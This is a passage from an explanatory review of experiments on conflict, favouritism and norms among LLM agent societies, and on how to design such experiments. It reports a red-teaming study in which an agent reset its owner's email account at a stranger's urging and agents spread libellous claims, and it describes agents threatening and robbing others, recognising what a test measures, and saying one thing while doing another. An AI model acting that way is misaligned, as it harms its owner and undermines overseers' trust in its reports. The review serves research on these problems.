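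Claude Sonnet 4.5 then reads each community's combined logs and tags events and patterns such as coalitions, aggression and territorial conflict. It can apply these tags loosely. One of the paper's examples of coalition formation is a message in which an agent greets two others and says it is ready to collaborate. Tag counts may therefore differ from how often agents actually formed alliances or attacked.

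Conflict was rare in all eight versions, and gifts and other help were common. Some quarrels ended quickly. In one, an agent called being11 repeatedly took energy from being14, which took some back in self-defence and warned that it would do so again. Being11 then said it was heading north to avoid conflict. It could leave because neither agent needed that spot, whereas the agents in Anthropic's migration experiment were all working on the same service.

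Another dispute lasted much longer because the agents conducted it through notes. Late in one run, an agent left a note ordering all agents to report to a "command hub" and threatening those that refused. Over the next hundred steps, agents left other notes calling for independence and declaring such orders outdated. In a later note, an agent threatened to destroy any unauthorised collaboration. This shows that agents can come to disagree about who makes the rules. The notes alone don't show whether any agent carried out the threats.

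Communities also developed habits of their own. On average, 41% of the agents in a community read a given note from it, compared with 6% of agents outside it. Some of this difference is expected, because agents were grouped into communities partly by whether they exchanged notes.

### More food, more aggression

At the community level, aggression, territorial conflict and displays of dominance were most frequent when food was plentiful. One agent took 20 units of energy from another and said it was "continuing to assert dominance in the area". In Leibo and colleagues' apple-gathering game, by contrast, agents attacked more when apples were scarce.

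Agents in the version with plentiful food also remembered the last 20 steps, instead of one as in the standard version. Agents with the longer memory but scarce food showed less of this aggression, so memory alone doesn't explain the result. The researchers suggest that agents free from hunger turned to defending territory. But the plentiful food was also spread evenly over the grid, and the agents there met more often and dealt more with other communities, so they may have had more opportunities to rob each other. Comparing the number of thefts per meeting would help to separate the two explanations.

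Reading shared notes may also help agents avoid conflict, perhaps because they can plan around each other. In the tags for single agents, aggression was highest, at 0.12 tags per agent, in a version with scarce food where agents could write notes but not read any. It was 0.093 with plentiful food. The version with unreadable notes differed from the standard one only in whether agents could read the notes, so it gives better evidence about a cause than most of what open-ended societies provide. Still, there was only about one aggression tag for every eight agents, in five runs, which is little data for drawing a conclusion.

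### Choosing whom to talk to

Agents can also divide by opinion. In *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents*, Piao, Lu and colleagues (2025) simulated thousands of agents that discussed political issues and built their own social network. The agents clustered with others who held similar views, and their opinions polarised.

Such clusters can form in two ways. An agent that supports a new tax may talk mostly to other supporters because it chose them for their views, or because it met them for some other reason and then came to agree with them. Both processes can happen together, with agents choosing like-minded partners who then strengthen their opinions. The final network looks much the same in each case, so finding the cause requires holding one process fixed, for example by assigning agents random partners that they cannot change.

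Like the camps in Caticha and colleagues' simulations, these clusters can form without following any label, and they don't by themselves involve hostile action.

### Real tools and human provocation

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six agents real email accounts, a chat server and control of their own virtual machines for two weeks in February 2026. Four ran Kimi K2.5 and two ran Claude Opus 4.6. The agents could rewrite their own standing instructions. Twenty researchers then tried to make them misbehave.

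Shapira and colleagues list several failures of agents with real tools, including sharing libellous claims with other agents. Chen's agents changed how they treated others according to what their logs contained, so an agent that stores a false accusation in its memory could likewise turn against another that has done nothing to it. However, the list doesn't show that agents share such claims out of hostility, or that those who receive them retaliate.

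People started most of the agents' actions. The software woke the agents regularly so that they could work unprompted, but they usually asked for instructions instead. In one case, a researcher asked an agent that belonged to someone else to keep a secret, then pressed it to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting an email, so it reset its whole email account after the researcher had twice approved the idea, and lost access to its mail. This damaged its owner's system, but the agent was trying to help the researcher and was not hostile to its owner.

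Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures are possible, which takes only one case. They did not try to estimate how often the failures happen. Because the researchers tried to provoke them, any estimate would have been higher than the rate in ordinary use.

The influence of people is even harder to trace on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that resembles Reddit. Shapira and colleagues report that 2.6 million agents registered in its first weeks. These agents don't necessarily act independently, because an owner can tell an agent what to post or give it a quarrelsome personality. If the agents in one forum insult outsiders, they may be copying each other, or their owners may have given them similar instructions. To distinguish between these explanations, a researcher would need the posts, the owners' instructions, and a record of what each agent had read before posting.

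## How experiments tell the causes apart

The logs of an open-ended society can show that an agent whose home burned down later threatened another agent, but not whether it would have made the threat without the fire. To find out, an experimenter needs other runs that differ in only one respect, such as having no fires.

Even a regular pattern can have several possible causes. Suppose agents with blue tags mostly vote together. They may be responding to the tags, they may be copies of one model that reason alike, or they may have seen each other vote together before. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) therefore judges an explanation by the measured effect of intervening on the proposed cause, rather than by the pattern. The effect should also hold for other models and wordings, and the logs should show the steps the explanation proposes, in the same order.

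### One change for each rival explanation

Hiding a label tests whether an effect depends on it. The factions in Del Giudice and colleagues' voting games disappeared without labels, but hiding a label also removes text from the prompt. Shuffling the labels among agents keeps that text, so it is better evidence that agents respond to the label rather than to the model behind it. A further control would keep colours in the prompts but give each agent a different one.

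Adding a stake tests whether agents still favour their group when giving means losing something themselves. Chen took a task in which agents had nothing to lose and changed its wording one phrase at a time. Adding the option to keep points reduced the share of all-or-nothing splits from more than half to zero.

Scripted histories remove the label's influence on earlier behaviour, and giving the candidates new names prevents the agents from recognising individuals. Chen's design also allows a check, because the label effect comes from decisions made without the log and so shouldn't change with a longer history. For gpt-5.6-terra, the effect stayed between 2.3 and 2.6 points as the history grew from 0 to 20 rounds.

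Scarcity is harder to vary on its own, because the prompt usually has to mention it. In one of Chen's experiments, three groups started with very different amounts of wealth. Agents in the poorest group favoured their own group more than agents in the richest did (for gpt-4.1, 5.5 points against 1.2), which is consistent with shortage encouraging favouritism. However, printing each agent's wealth next to its name reduced favouritism even when everyone had the same amount. Experiments should therefore compare a prompt about shortage with an equally detailed prompt about plenty, rather than with one that doesn't mention resources.

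Telling all three agents in Anthropic's migration experiment to use Rust would remove the conflict over languages, but each agent might still replace the others' versions with its own. Giving each agent a different part of one Rust program would remove that conflict too. A separate set of runs could keep the conflicting instructions and add a message channel, without also telling the agents to solve the problem together.

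| Change | Rival explanation it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the labels | Agents would split without labels | Why agents respond to labels |
| Shuffle the labels | Copies of one model side with each other | Whether agents prefer their group or use the label to coordinate |
| Add a stake | Agents favour their group only when it costs nothing | Whether a change reflects preference or generosity |
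| Script the history | The label influenced the earlier behaviour | Whether agents conform, repay others or repeat themselves |
| Replace the names | Agents recognise individuals | How the label affects the treatment of known members |
| Change the scarcity | Agents harm others to get something scarce | Whether they respond to the shortage or to reading about it |
| Make the instructions compatible | Agents fight even without clashing orders | Whether not knowing each other's orders also matters |
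| Open a message channel | Agents fight because they can't explain themselves | Whether they use the channel for truces, threats or collusion |

If removing a factor ends the effect, the effect depended on it in that setting. Del Giudice and colleagues showed this for labels in their games, but other agents may split without labels, as the agents that clustered by political opinion did. To show that a cause is enough by itself, an experimenter has to add it to a setting with none of the other possible causes.

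### How a simulation can produce its own result

Changing one thing at a time doesn't help identify a cause if the prompt already tells agents what to do. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), by Zhou, Huang and colleagues, examines this and other flaws in simulations of human society. The September 2026 version checks 576 studies from 350 papers against six principles.

| Principle | What it requires | Studies that fail |
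|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality, values or role | 14.6% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to what other agents do, not to figures supplied by the researcher | 7.4% |
| Memory | Agents keep information from one round to the next | 16.5% |
| Minimal control | The prompt doesn't push agents towards the expected result | 53.3% |
| Unawareness | Models can't work out what the experiment is testing | 62.3% |
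| Realism | Researchers compare the result with data on people, not only with a theory | 63.9% |

These percentages leave out studies that reported too little to judge. 91.1% of the studies failed at least one principle, and only 14 passed all six.

To test whether studies hide their purpose from the agents, Zhou and colleagues gave each study's instructions to six recent models and asked what the study was about. The models were right 65.2% of the time, and a study failed if at least three of them recognised it. All the studies of bargaining and dividing a sum failed, compared with only one in eight open-ended societies. Experimenters therefore have to choose between points games, which can isolate one cause but are easy for models to recognise, and simulated towns, which are harder to recognise but mix many causes.

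An earlier review of 39 papers, using older models, found a recognition rate of 50.8%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the problem grows as models improve. That is plausible, but the difference could also arise because the two reviews covered different papers. A model that can name an experiment when asked may not use that knowledge when it takes part in one.

Zhou and colleagues then repeated five published experiments with changes to meet the principles.

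| Experiment | Main change | Original result | Result after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of false news | Removed an instruction to show confirmation bias | 56% believed it | 33% believed it |
| Friends and enemies | Agents inferred relationships from conversation instead of reading a list | 61% of trios were balanced | 34% were balanced |
| Telephone game | Removed an instruction to pass the message on accurately | Meaning changed slowly | Meaning changed faster |
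| Following the majority | Replaced counts of others' answers with a discussion | More switching | Less switching |
| Growth of a social network | Hid how many friends each agent had | A few agents had very many friends | The same pattern |

(A trio is balanced if all three are friends, all three are enemies, or two friends share an enemy.)

According to the figures in the table, the false-news and friendship effects shrank by about two-fifths and the network result held up, although Zhou and colleagues say that such effects often vanish or reverse. They chose these five studies partly because each broke the rule on minimal control or unawareness, so the results don't show how often published effects would shrink.

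The friendship experiment gives the best evidence that recognising a theory can change behaviour. In the original design, agents often cited social balance theory in their reasoning. In the new design, an agent whose two friends were enemies usually stayed friends with both. Zhou and colleagues also introduced the changes in steps. Conversation alone made almost no difference. The share of balanced trios was 14 points lower when agents also had different personalities, and 26 points lower when the theory was concealed as well. The steps appear to be cumulative, so about half of the drop came from the personalities rather than from concealing the theory.

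The result on following the majority is harder to interpret. An agent that has to infer the others' views from a discussion may be less sure of them than one that reads "ten others chose A", and it could follow the majority less often for that reason alone.

How far these principles apply to research on hostile agents depends on what a study claims. Zhou and colleagues exempt studies that ask how a group of machines behaves, since such a group doesn't have to resemble a human society. For example, three identical copies of Claude fail the profile principle, but Anthropic wanted to know what such copies would do. Steering and recognition still matter when a study claims to have found a cause. Researchers can deliberately vary a factor, such as the threat statements in the simulated town, without breaking the rule on minimal control. The invitation to assert dominance in Emergence World probably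 does break that rule, since Emergence World could run without it and might then be less violent.

Researchers can reduce the problem of recognition by testing a prediction that the familiar theory doesn't make, as Chen did with histories in which a group favoured outsiders. Zhou and colleagues also suggest using models trained only on old texts. A model trained on nothing written after 1950 can't have learned about Tajfel's experiments, but it might be too weak to run a simulated town.

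### When a shared behaviour counts as a norm

Agents may all behave the same way without influencing each other. Anagnou and Salge give the example of animals in a dry landscape that all drink at the same water source. An observer sees perfect conformity, but each animal goes there because it has water.

Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) argue in *Behavior Is Not Enough* that researchers should evaluate norms by the mechanism that produces them. According to Chen, they want researchers to base claims of emergence on ablations, experiments that remove one part of the proposed mechanism to see whether the behaviour disappears.

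Anagnou and Salge would start from behaviour and look for the mechanism afterwards. Researchers who define a norm by human abilities, such as understanding what others believe, will overlook norms that machines maintain in another way. The two positions are compatible in practice, because Anagnou and Salge's tests also involve removing things. They require that repeated runs can settle on different behaviours, and they ask whether agents reward or punish each other depending on whether they follow the pattern. An experimenter can test this by removing the agents' ability to reward and punish. If the pattern disappears, the agents were maintaining it. If it persists, they may have maintained it earlier, or something else may be causing it.

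In De Marzo and colleagues' experiment, the thousand agents moved towards the majority's opinion but could not reward or punish anyone. By this test, their agreement was not a norm of their own. Anagnou and Salge call such behaviour an emulated regularity, in which a model reproduces a habit that people maintained in the communities whose writing it learned from.

Agents can also affect each other strongly without having a norm. Anagnou and Salge describe trading firms that race to react to prices first. A special cable cut the round trip between Chicago and New York from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and microwave links later cut it to 8.5. Each firm's speed costs the others money, but every such market moves towards the fastest possible speed, so the firms are responding to an incentive rather than a norm. Holding frequent auctions instead of trading continuously would end the race.

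Another rival explanation is that an agent that follows a norm might be copying everything the group does, rather than working out what the group punishes. *NormGym* (2026) separates the two explanations by giving all the established agents a harmless, irrelevant habit. A newcomer running GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook this habit for the norm, and in six of eight settings it still completed its task every time without breaking the norm. But it had already succeeded every time in these settings.

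*Reading the Room* (2026) reports that models in a debating community copied unnecessary behaviours, and kept doing so even when they were penalised for it. An agent that joins a hostile group might therefore copy the group's attacks without learning any rule about whom to attack.

The behaviour may also depend on who is present. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, players scripted to act altruistically made language-model agents cooperate more in a public goods game, where players pay into a pot that benefits everyone. Further tests suggested that the agents were complying for strategic reasons and hadn't adopted a norm of cooperation.

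### Crossing three causes in eight cells

Experiments that change one thing at a time can miss causes that only work together. A factorial design tests every combination of settings. Three factors with two settings each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, called cells.

Take the twenty warehouse agents again, ten with blue tags and ten with green. The experimenter varies three things:

- **Labels:** agents either see each other's colours or don't.
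- **Stake:** agents can give each other computing time. It comes either from an unlimited reserve or from the giver's own allowance.
- **Instructions:** all agents have orders to write every date with the day first, or half of them have orders to write every date with the month first.

The outcome is the number of hostile acts in a run, such as deleting another agent's records or locking it out.

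The experimenter must give the month-first instruction to five blue agents and five green ones. If all the green agents received it, a green tag would identify an agent that is about to undo a blue agent's work, so the label would no longer be arbitrary.

The following averages are invented to show how to read such a design.

| Instructions | Stake | Labels hidden | Labels visible |
|---|---|---|---|
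| Compatible | No | 1 | 1 |
| Compatible | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| Incompatible | No | 4 | 8 |
| Incompatible | Yes | 5 | 9 |

A main effect is the average difference one factor makes across all settings of the others. The four cells with visible labels average 5 hostile acts and the four with hidden labels average 3, so the main effect of visible labels is 2. The stake has a main effect of 1, and incompatible instructions have a main effect of 5.

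The main effect of labels is misleading here, because labels never add 2 acts. They add none when the instructions are compatible and 4 when they clash. This is an interaction, which means that the effect of one factor depends on another. The size of the interaction is the difference between the two effects:

(effect of labels with incompatible instructions) − (effect of labels with compatible instructions) = 4 − 0 = 4

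In this invented world, labels make existing fights worse but don't start them. An experimenter who tested only compatible instructions would conclude that labels are harmless, while one who tested only clashing instructions might overestimate their effect. The stake adds one act in every row and column, so it doesn't interact with the other factors.

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) varies both how fast a shared resource grows back and how selfish the agents harvesting it are, with ten runs per condition. An altruistic population did best when the resource grew back slowly, but a mixed one did better when it grew back quickly, so whether altruism helped the group depended on how scarce the resource was.

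### Why runs, not agents, are counted

With nine runs in each cell, the warehouse experiment would have 72 runs and 1,440 agents. The agents in a run influence each other, so they can't be counted as 1,440 separate observations.

The formula for the variance of demand on a shared resource also shows how much information this loses. If the average correlation between agents in a run is ρ, then *N* agents give about as much information as *N* / [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ] independent ones. With 20 agents and a correlation of 0.5, that is 20/10.5, or about 2. Adding more agents to each run would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would give no more information than 1/ρ = 2 independent agents.

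The number of runs needed in each of two cells is approximately

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ²

where δ is the difference the experimenter wants to detect and σ is the standard deviation between runs. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 from a power of 80%, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For a difference of 2 points and a standard deviation of 1.5,

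n = 2 × 7.84 × 2.25 / 4 = 8.8

which is about nine runs per cell. (An ordinary t-test needs about ten, because it also has to estimate the standard deviation from these few runs.)

The factorial design uses these runs efficiently because each main effect compares 36 runs with 36 others. Nine runs per cell are therefore enough to detect a main effect of about 1 point. An interaction between two factors has to be about 2 points to be detected, and one involving all three factors about 4, so a small study that finds no interactions may have had too few runs.

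Real societies can vary much more than this example. The five identical towns that Hyland-Wood and colleagues ran had between 2 and 123 crimes, with an average of 52 and a standard deviation of about 52. By the same formula, detecting a change that halves crime would take about 63 runs per condition. This estimate is rough because five runs are too few to measure the variation well and crime counts are very uneven.

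### Errors in measuring the outcome

Total counts of each type of action can hide favouritism, as they did in Lee's simulation, and can make a trivial change look important. Lee pooled 10,000 turns per condition and found a statistically significant change in the mix of actions for all six models, even Llama, whose mix hardly changed. With so many turns, almost any change can be significant, and the test wrongly treated turns from the same run as independent. Counting actions by sender and recipient, and using one result per run, avoids both problems.

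Using a language model to judge hostility introduces another source of error. Zhou and colleagues had six models judge whether studies' prompts steered agents towards a result. GPT-5.6 Terra passed 28% of the studies, while Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 73%. The models' agreement with human judgements of 33 simulations ranged from 0.24 to 0.61 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Unlike people, the models often treated an ordinary personality description as steering, so the audit's 53.3% failure rate for minimal control may be too high.

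Labelling mistakes matter more when hostile acts are rare. In Abdurahman and colleagues' town, the judge labelled about one action in a thousand as hostile. If it wrongly labelled one harmless action in 2,000 as hostile, half of the recorded hostility would be false. The threat statements could also have made agents describe harmless actions in angrier words, which would cause more mistakes in the runs where the experimenters expected more hostility. People could check for this by judging a sample of actions from every condition without knowing which condition each came from.

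An agent's own explanation of its behavior can't replace an experiment. Lee compared the reasons agents gave when they dealt with their own group and with the other group. Agents running on three of the models mentioned a group more often when they were being kind to their own group, while agents running on the other three did so more often when they dealt with the other group. Lee takes both patterns as evidence that the agents reasoned deliberately about groups, but the comparison is a poor test of that claim if opposite results both support it.

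What agents say can also differ from what they do. In one of Chen's tests, 79–89% of agents on three models said they still preferred their old group after moving to a new one, yet they gave more points to strangers with the new group's label. Anagnou and Salge likewise warn that an agent may apologise and promise to change after a punishment but then not change.

Testing many models and conditions produces false discoveries. Chen ran 1,115 tests on individual models, and about 56 would pass a 5% threshold by chance even if none of the effects were real. Chen therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which tightens the threshold so that, on average, no more than a chosen share of the reported discoveries are false. For the four tests on each configuration, Del Giudice and colleagues used the stricter Holm–Bonferroni method, which limits the chance of even one false discovery among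 the four.

The opposite mistake is to treat a result that isn't significant as proof of no effect. In the telephone game, Zhou and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between agents given no instruction about accuracy and agents told to be as inaccurate as possible (p = 0.079). The two groups may still have differed by an amount too small for the experiment to detect. To support a claim of no effect, Chen used an equivalence test, which requires evidence that the effect is smaller than a chosen size, in this case 1 point in either direction.
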